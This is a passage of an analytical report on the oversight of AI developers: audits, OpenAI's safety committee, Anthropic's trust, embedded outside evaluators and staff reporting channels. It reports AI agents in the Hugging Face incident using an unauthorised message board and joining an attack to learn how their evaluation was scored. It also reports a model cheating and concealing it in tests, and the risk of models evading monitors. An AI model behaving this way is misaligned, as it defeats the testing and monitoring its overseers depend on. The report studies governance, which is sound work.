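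Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that leaks, doubts about independence and the burden on safety teams remain problems. They also leave open how to audit controls that exist only in AI, such as tests of a model's behaviour. This last gap seems the most serious, because an experienced auditor can check whether a test was run before a release but needs a specialist to judge whether the test was any good. Many of the best specialists already work for the companies or their evaluators.

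### One audit from sample to finding

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test its safeguards before releasing any model above a danger threshold. The auditor starts with a list of the past year's releases, taken from the systems that deliver models to users, and compares it with the safety team's own list. A release that bypassed the team would be missing from the team's list, so the comparison should reveal cases like Microsoft's early GPT-4 trials in India.

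Say the company made thirty releases, six of them above the threshold. The auditor examines all six, because one bad release could do serious harm. The auditor also examines several of the other twenty-four, to see whether staff had good grounds for placing them below the threshold. For each of the six, the auditor might make the following checks.

| Question | Evidence | What counts as a failure |
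|---|---|---|
| Did testing finish before release? | Dated test logs and delivery records | Users had the model before the last required test ended |
| Did staff test what they released? | Digital fingerprints of both versions, and the safeguard settings | The versions differ and nobody assessed the difference |
| Did the safeguards pass? | Raw results, and the minimum score recorded before testing | A score fell short without an approved exception, or someone lowered the minimum afterwards |
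| Did the decision-maker have the results? | The approval record and interviews | The approval came first, or the summary left out a bad result |
| Can someone else get the same result? | A specialist's repeat of some of the tests | The safeguards do clearly worse the second time |

Missing evidence is also a failure, since the company cannot show that it kept its promise. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example in which a company's routine deletion schedule erased conversation records before anyone could investigate an incident. They rate the finding as medium and propose keeping records of flagged conversations for longer, perhaps 90 days.

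The manager responsible for the control must respond to an audit finding with a remedy, a named owner and a deadline. The chief audit executive then reports the finding and the response to the board, and later asks for proof that the remedy is in place. A sensible board would want to hear about a failure on a dangerous model immediately, not at its next scheduled meeting. The public would normally hear nothing, and a regulator would normally hear only if a law or a voluntary promise required the company to report it.

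This kind of audit checks whether a company kept its promise, however weak that promise was. OpenAI's single week of testing for GPT-4o would pass if the team completed every required test before the launch. An audit also happens mostly after the decisions it reviews. Stopping a release requires authority over the chief executive, which belongs to the directors or whoever can replace them.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

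The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the business that builds and sells OpenAI's models. In September 2024 OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. The other members at the time were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said its leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns.

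The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025 because OpenAI wanted to restructure. The company had first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have opposed the change. After they pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and each attorney general promised not to object if certain conditions were met.

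The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the conditions in a memorandum with OpenAI, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists closely matching ones. The main conditions on safety are these:

- The nonprofit's board alone appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
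- The safety committee belongs to the nonprofit and can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.
- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

California also secured regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and the right to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review major transactions. A court in San Francisco would settle disputes. Unlike most corporate committees, the committee therefore has an outside authority with a legal interest in whether it keeps its powers.

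The committee's remit goes beyond catastrophes. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", which can include a chatbot that harms people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra.

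Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He also said that its requests for more information had delayed other models and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, calls the testimony encouraging but points out that the public does not know which models were involved or why.

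In November 2023, before the committee existed, OpenAI's board used a much stronger power when it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The power to dismiss a chief executive is of little use if the company cannot function without him. Delaying one model is a much smaller step, so the power to do that may be more useful.

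### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave the role of outside overseer to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust cannot halt a release itself. It would have to persuade the directors to do so or replace the ones it elects.

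According to Anthropic, the trustees also advise the board and management. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post (loops, 2026), reports that the company must notify the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The agreement governing the Trust was not public when the post appeared on 7 October, so outsiders could not tell how shareholders might change or dissolve the Trust.

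The Trust is known to have used its power only to appoint directors. In early October, it had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats, ordinary shareholders two, and investors with preferred shares one. The Trust had left one of its seats empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The board therefore had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. While the seat was empty, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted the others even if all three had agreed.

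Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public changes the balance of control again. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, keeps the Trust's right to elect a majority of the board. It also creates a share for the company's seven founders, who include the chief executive and the president. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company will have five classes of common stock, one of which the public can buy.

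The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together will be able to overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will gain real control only once enough founders have left. He also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The latest appointment does not settle whether he is right about its purpose. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported in October that the new trustee was a physical scientist. Stubbs may well be able to question technical evidence, but he built his reputation outside AI.

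### Google, Meta and xAI

Much less is public about the other three companies. In 2025, none of their frameworks explicitly gave a board committee or an outside body the power to stop a release. Their boards still have general authority over management and may receive reports on AI risk, but the companies have not explained what any such reports contain. There seems to be no public record of any of the three boards halting a model.

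Concentrated voting power makes such a step less likely. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds a majority of its shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who oppose him. Musk has similar control over xAI. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but do not manage it day to day. With the founders' support, Alphabet's board could therefore overrule the chief executive, but it would struggle to overrule the founders themselves.

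### Whether directors know enough

Directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the managers they supervise. This is a serious weakness in any industry, and it is worse in AI because few outsiders could correct a misleading briefing. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), calling the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. If the committee delayed two models, as Kolter testified, its control is not wholly illusory.

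The Hugging Face break-in is a harder case. OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board since May 2026. In late June, staff linked suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier escapes. If the responders saw no need to stop the test, they may also have seen no reason to alert the directors, which would have left the board uninformed without anyone deceiving it.

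The chair's right to attend meetings of the business's board only partly helps, because that board also depends on management. In September 2026 the campaign found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the business "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, even though its committee can stop a release.

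OpenAI has since added expertise. Paul Christiano, who helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee on 9 September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His background makes him much harder to mislead with a reassuring chart, but he can still ask only about problems he has some reason to suspect.

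Staff sometimes supply such reasons directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni did so in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, when they wrote to the committee after OpenAI dismissed them. Internal audit would supply them routinely, which is the best argument for linking it to board oversight. For example, an auditor could have checked in June whether OpenAI's monitors covered its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors of the models' written reasoning had not run on the tests in question.

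It is unclear which committee such an auditor would report to at OpenAI. The California memorandum puts the safety committee in the nonprofit but requires an Audit and Risk Committee in the business. An auditor who reported only to the business's committee might find a serious safety failure and have no direct way to tell the people who can halt a release. The simplest solution would be to send safety findings to both committees.

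### Whose interests directors must serve

Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. These duties do not oblige them to release a dangerous model, because a disaster would hurt shareholders too. In 2021 a Delaware court allowed shareholders to sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so harm to shareholders is an incomplete guide when a model could do far more damage than that to the public.

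OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider other interests besides those of shareholders. The board decides how to weigh these interests, according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in doing so. Only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over the balance, so a member of the public endangered by a release could not. When Anthropic created the Trust, it judged this legal form insufficient because it permits directors to consider the public interest without making them accountable to the public.

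As written, OpenAI's rule is stricter. Anthropic's directors balance safety against financial interests, while OpenAI's are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide on safety and security. However, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or its definition of a safety or security decision. A launch date, for example, is a commercial decision, but it can also affect safety by leaving too little time for testing.

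The people applying OpenAI's rule also have mixed loyalties. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the business's board, and two who joined in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Christiano may satisfy the condition for a second director who serves only the nonprofit, since his statement mentions no seat on the business's board. The nonprofit owns about a quarter of the business, worth close to $200 billion, and wants to spend the proceeds on charity. Even a director who cares only about the mission could therefore see a financial reason to favour a release. Anthropic's trustees do not face that conflict, because their special share carries no right to profits.

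A stock listing would leave OpenAI's public benefit status and its agreement with California in place, but it would bring in investors who watch quarterly results, which could make a long delay harder to accept. OpenAI reportedly plans to list in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The nonprofit must already give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to surrender its power to appoint directors. That gives the attorney general enough time to prepare a challenge, though the memorandum does not give the state an automatic veto.

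At Anthropic, the founders' votes would protect the company from outside shareholders who wanted faster releases. But those votes also protect the founders from everyone else, and the founders include the managers the board is supposed to supervise. The company also expects to be a "controlled company" on Nasdaq, which would exempt it from some rules on independent directors. Nasdaq, unlike the New York Stock Exchange, does not require an internal audit function, so listing there would not by itself give Anthropic's directors one.

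## Outside evaluators inside the company

Internal auditors and directors depend on the company for information, and the public rarely hears their conclusions. External evaluators are outside organisations that test a company's models or examine its safety practices. They can often publish their findings, and they do not answer to the chief executive. For years, most evaluators worked through an interface to a nearly finished model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let some of them work inside their companies.

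### Testing, auditing and investigating

Outside evaluators do three different jobs, though people often call all of them audits. Testing establishes what a model can do or tends to do. An audit establishes whether a company follows its own rules, and an investigation establishes what happened in a particular incident and why. A good result in one is only weak evidence about the others, because a model can do well in tests at a company that ignores its own rules.

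Testing mainly requires access to the model, preferably in several versions. In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had supplied the final model, a version without guardrails, the model's raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about the company. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. The result was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure robust, but still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, partly because of benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

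In the same evaluation, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected the model's cheating and concealment and had told METR about them, because OpenAI would then probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. But a later model with a clean record might be well behaved or might have learned to evade the monitors. METR wrote that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to internal systems. Apollo Research counts evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, among the main limits of testing only the finished model.

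An audit requires documents, internal records and staff who can explain them. Some outside work has moved toward this. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company rather than a single model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models were publicly released. The exercise still fell short of an audit, because METR relied on what the developers shared about their own practices, and the developers approved what METR could disclose.

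Outsiders can also review a company's evidence without repeating its experiments. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company published. OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations have the equipment to do this, so outside experts examined the method and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. This was a sensible use of scarce experts, although they depended on OpenAI to have run the experiments properly.

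In September 2026 OpenAI invited assessors to examine its safety cases, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether the team followed the conditions each safety case sets. The second check is an auditor's job, because testing a model can't show whether the team followed those conditions.

An investigation needs records from the time of the incident and, to explain human decisions, interviews with the people who made them. In August 2026 METR published a "brief independent investigation" of the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the agents in the Hugging Face incident. It found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. The finding about motive depends on what the agents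 wrote at the time, so nobody could have reached it by testing the model afterwards. To learn why OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the test in June, investigators would need to interview the staff as well as read the agents' records.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside the company. Two, Apollo Research and METR, had tested its models before. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models, and Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for understanding how models behave. The table draws on OpenAI's text as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) and on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Reward hacking, in the last row, means earning a high score in a way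 the designers did not intend.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Training runs, in order to find and fix problems | The internal workings of models |
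| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, records of its attempts at tasks, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents |

Goodfire's role differs from the others because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve the models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right. The work may make the models safer, but it does little to make OpenAI answerable to anyone else.

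OpenAI agreed on a subject with each assessor, and some assessors have more freedom within theirs than others. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within one training run. Apollo will assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

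Transluce's staff have six weeks of secure, on-site access from early December, using devices and a workspace that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each person and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is necessary because a thief could do great damage with an unreleased model. But a company could also use screening to keep out an evaluator it found troublesome, and Transluce's announcement does not mention an appeal process specifically for rejections.

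**Staff interviews.** Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

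The confirmation rule is defensible, because an engineer may be mistaken about a system that another team runs. The rule on unapproved staff is harder to defend. Employees who know about a serious problem are the ones an assessor would most want to meet, and they may be unwilling to discuss it if their employer has to know about the conversation first.

**Disputes.** If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact at the company. It can then appeal to executives and to the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, and can also raise concerns directly with the committee. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. This is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives directors who can stop a release some evidence that management has not filtered.

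**Conflicts of interest.** OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". These normally require people to wait before moving between an evaluator and the company it evaluated, or before assessing a former employer. A wait of only a few weeks would hardly discourage an assessor from hoping for a job offer. Transluce's published terms mention screening for conflicts but no cooling-off period.

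**Publication and delay.** OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods". The term comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw gives the company time to fix it before telling the public. Constantin reported that OpenAI's September principles included time to fix findings before publication and a right to request redactions. Delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could exploit, but less sense for a finding that the company skipped a test, because publishing that wouldn't help an attacker.

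Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can disclose whether these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo plans two public reports, and its terms also bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Another restriction in Transluce's agreement has no such safeguard. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about any internal-only model. The public will therefore see findings only about models that outsiders can already use and test to some extent. The safety committee will see the rest, which is useful, but Transluce cannot warn anyone else if the committee does nothing.

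### The promise of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and a similar pledge from Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The November agreements do not provide that access. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee.

Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. Von Arx argued that interviews help evaluators because employees can tell them what they are missing. This objection is strong because an assessor with a list of approved documents can check the risks that OpenAI has thought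 of, but the company's worst failures in 2026 were ones that its tests were not designed to catch.

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety staff the company later dismissed. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

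OpenAI's reply explains why a company might start small, but Altman did not mention a small start when he made his promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's September commitment. OpenAI instead presented the programme as fulfilling what it had agreed under the White House Accord, and it may well do so.

OpenAI and Apollo Research soon disagreed over the programme's scope. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced that six of its staff would spend four months assessing models throughout training, evaluation and internal deployment. By early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had complained that OpenAI interpreted the assignment as "one part of one model's training". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according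 to researchers at Nightingale, these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

The two sides may partly be talking about different periods, since OpenAI's announcement described only the first stage of Apollo's access in detail. But if Meinke is right about the whole assignment, Apollo could not assess the claim about internal use, because records from one part of training do not show what a model did when staff later used it. The episode also shows why Apollo's right to discuss its working conditions matters. The public might never have heard about the disagreement under a confidentiality agreement like those OpenAI used in 2025, which made the contract's own terms confidential.

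### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best available evidence of what broader access can achieve. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI to find out how much AI was speeding up AI development. This matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour.

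METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

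METR also guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Benchmark scores alone cannot separate AI's contribution from that of additional staff or computing power, so METR relied heavily on internal data and interviews for this part of the assessment.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended significantly on that material. It included a table of the important evidence that it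 could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since an account of what makes AI research faster would help its competitors and could add to the risk that METR was studying. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a different expert might have reached a different conclusion. Having to trust METR is better than having to trust Anthropic, but readers still can't check whether METR chose the best interpretation.

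METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company wrote privately. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models as a whole. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company was less confident in private. Its central estimate in the unpublished text was just below two, and it wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

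The public statement understated the acceleration by leaving out how close the figure was and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. It was literally consistent with the central estimate, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. The omission mattered because the company's policy attaches consequences to faster progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current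 models.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May 2026, when it reviewed the corresponding section of the company's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. In March 2026, METR had reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. It had read the unredacted text and assessed the redactions as well as the argument. These reviews show that an evaluator with privileged access can still publish unwelcome findings, but not how it would behave if a finding threatened a major release.

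### Who controls the evaluator

An evaluator with good access may still be reluctant to use it. Its independence depends on who pays it, who can end the work, who decides what it publishes, and where its staff expect to work next.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for analysing data. Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs. Other evaluators accept money. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it offered compensation to all its outside assessors, that some declined it, and that payment never depended on the results. That rule prevents the crudest form of influence, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again may still soften its criticism without being asked.

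An unpaid evaluator can still lose its access, which is valuable in itself. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce is writing its first report while it waits for OpenAI to agree to the second assessment. Transluce did not say in its announcement whether OpenAI could end the current pilot early, but OpenAI can decline to start another. The evaluator can also leave and say why, but it would lose access to the evidence that makes its opinion valuable.

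The terms on which outside evaluators can publish have improved noticeably within a year. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required outside testers to get its written approval before publishing anything, and treated results as confidential if the model was not public when the tester wanted to publish. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's text. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But it pointed out that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

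The agreements of late 2026 replaced this general veto with a right to redact, and allowed evaluators to reveal how redactions affected their work. This is an improvement because readers can now distinguish an evaluator that found nothing from one that could not discuss what it found. OpenAI's ban on results about internal-only models is an important exception.

Staff move between evaluators and developers, which is hard to avoid because so few people have the necessary skills. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI committee that hears assessors' complaints. People who design public oversight also move to the companies. Among those who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. There is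 no sign that any of these people acted improperly. An evaluator who has worked at a developer knows where to look for problems, but an assessor who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to soften criticism of it.

A company's commercial ties can create a larger conflict of interest than an individual's job prospects. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible purchase on that scale would still be an obvious conflict if Goodfire had to publish damaging findings about OpenAI.

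Financial auditors face similar problems, and they too are paid by the companies they audit. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had recently earned about $25 million a year from auditing it and $27 million from other services. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following year. The act made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and overseeing a listed company's auditor, and banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also barred a firm from auditing a company if someone in one of the company's top financial jobs had worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. Finally, it created a public body that inspects auditors.

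A listed company that changes its auditor must announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with the departing auditor. If a company withholds essential records, the auditor can decline to give an opinion, which would alarm investors and could endanger the company's listing. By contrast, an AI developer that restricts an outside evaluator faces mainly bad publicity.

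Financial auditors also follow detailed common standards, while AI evaluators are only starting to write theirs. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard on minimum operating conditions, which would make assessments easier to compare. The harder problem is technical. Accountants broadly agree on how to check whether a company has the cash it reports, but nobody has an equally reliable way to check whether a model would betray its developer.

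### Legal requirements for outside audits

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must explain in its safety framework how it approaches the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When it releases a model, it must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it could comply by reporting that none did. The law does not require independent audits. An earlier draft would have required them yearly from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

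New York's RAISE Act follows the same model from 1 January 2027, and its amended text requires disclosure but not a yearly outside audit. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. Developers there may still need an auditor, since states can copy SB 53's disclosure rules and add duties of their own.

The European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. The act lets companies evaluate their own models, though the Commission can appoint independent experts to examine a model. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, however, must generally use independent external evaluators. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search for a qualified evaluator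 and cannot find one.

These European rules cover the testing of models and do not require an outside audit of whether the company follows its own procedures. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires such audits in a related industry. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year, and the auditor may not sell them related services in the year before or after the audit.

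## How staff raise concerns, and what stops them

Outside evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them, usually for a few weeks. Employees are there all year and may know that somebody skipped a test or that a manager ignored a warning. An employee who reports such a thing is a whistleblower, whether the report goes to a compliance officer, a regulator or a newspaper. Many concerns never need a formal report, because a colleague fixes the problem. Formal channels are for cases in which the people responsible disagree with the concern or are themselves at fault.

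### Following a concern through OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is detailed enough to follow a case through it. Suppose an OpenAI engineer had noticed in June 2026 that the monitors of the models' written reasoning were not running on the company's cybersecurity tests, a gap that did exist.

OpenAI distinguishes reports of misconduct from reports of an "AI Safety Concern". Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, including intentionally violating OpenAI's AI safety policies. An AI Safety Concern is a good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers or society, and OpenAI lists weak monitoring as an example. An engineer who reported that monitors were off would be raising a safety concern, unless somebody had deliberately broken a rule by leaving them off.

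That classification matters because OpenAI promises more to people who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge their reports within two business days and checks that whoever handles the case has no conflict of interest. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews those involved and discusses the findings with HR and the appropriate manager. The person who reported the misconduct should normally hear something within 30 days. If the complaint was about harassment or retaliation (punishment for making a report), the company may check 30 to 45 days after closing the case whether the person has suffered for reporting it. OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee of a serious allegation.

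The company prefers that engineers raise safety concerns in ordinary research and launch meetings, because judging such concerns takes a lot of context. This is reasonable when the people in the meeting are willing to listen. If they aren't, an engineer can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that accepts anonymous messages and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

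Compliance then consults experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, not whether the engineer is right. If they are, it can treat the matter as a business or policy decision and take no further action. If not, it can take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the directors' Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell the engineer when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

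Compliance could easily have dismissed the engineer's concern under this procedure. Staff had advised in late June that the tests did not need to stop, so Compliance might have found that qualified people had considered the question and, correctly by the rules, closed the case a few weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. The policy also does not list the board as a place where staff can take a report, so the directors who can halt a release might never have heard about the concern.

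The engineer could also have reported the concern outside the company. OpenAI tells staff that they may report to a regulator, the police, Congress or the California attorney general's hotline without notifying the company, and promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. This list does not include journalists or independent safety researchers. Under the same policy, unauthorised disclosure to third parties, "including media leaks", is misconduct.

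A supplement for European Union countries offers more protection, because the law there requires it. Under it, going public may be protected if earlier reports led to no proper action, if the danger is imminent, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. It also covers former employees and job applicants. The main text leaves them out, so an engineer in San Francisco who reports a problem after resigning gets little protection from the policy.

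### What Anthropic and the others publish

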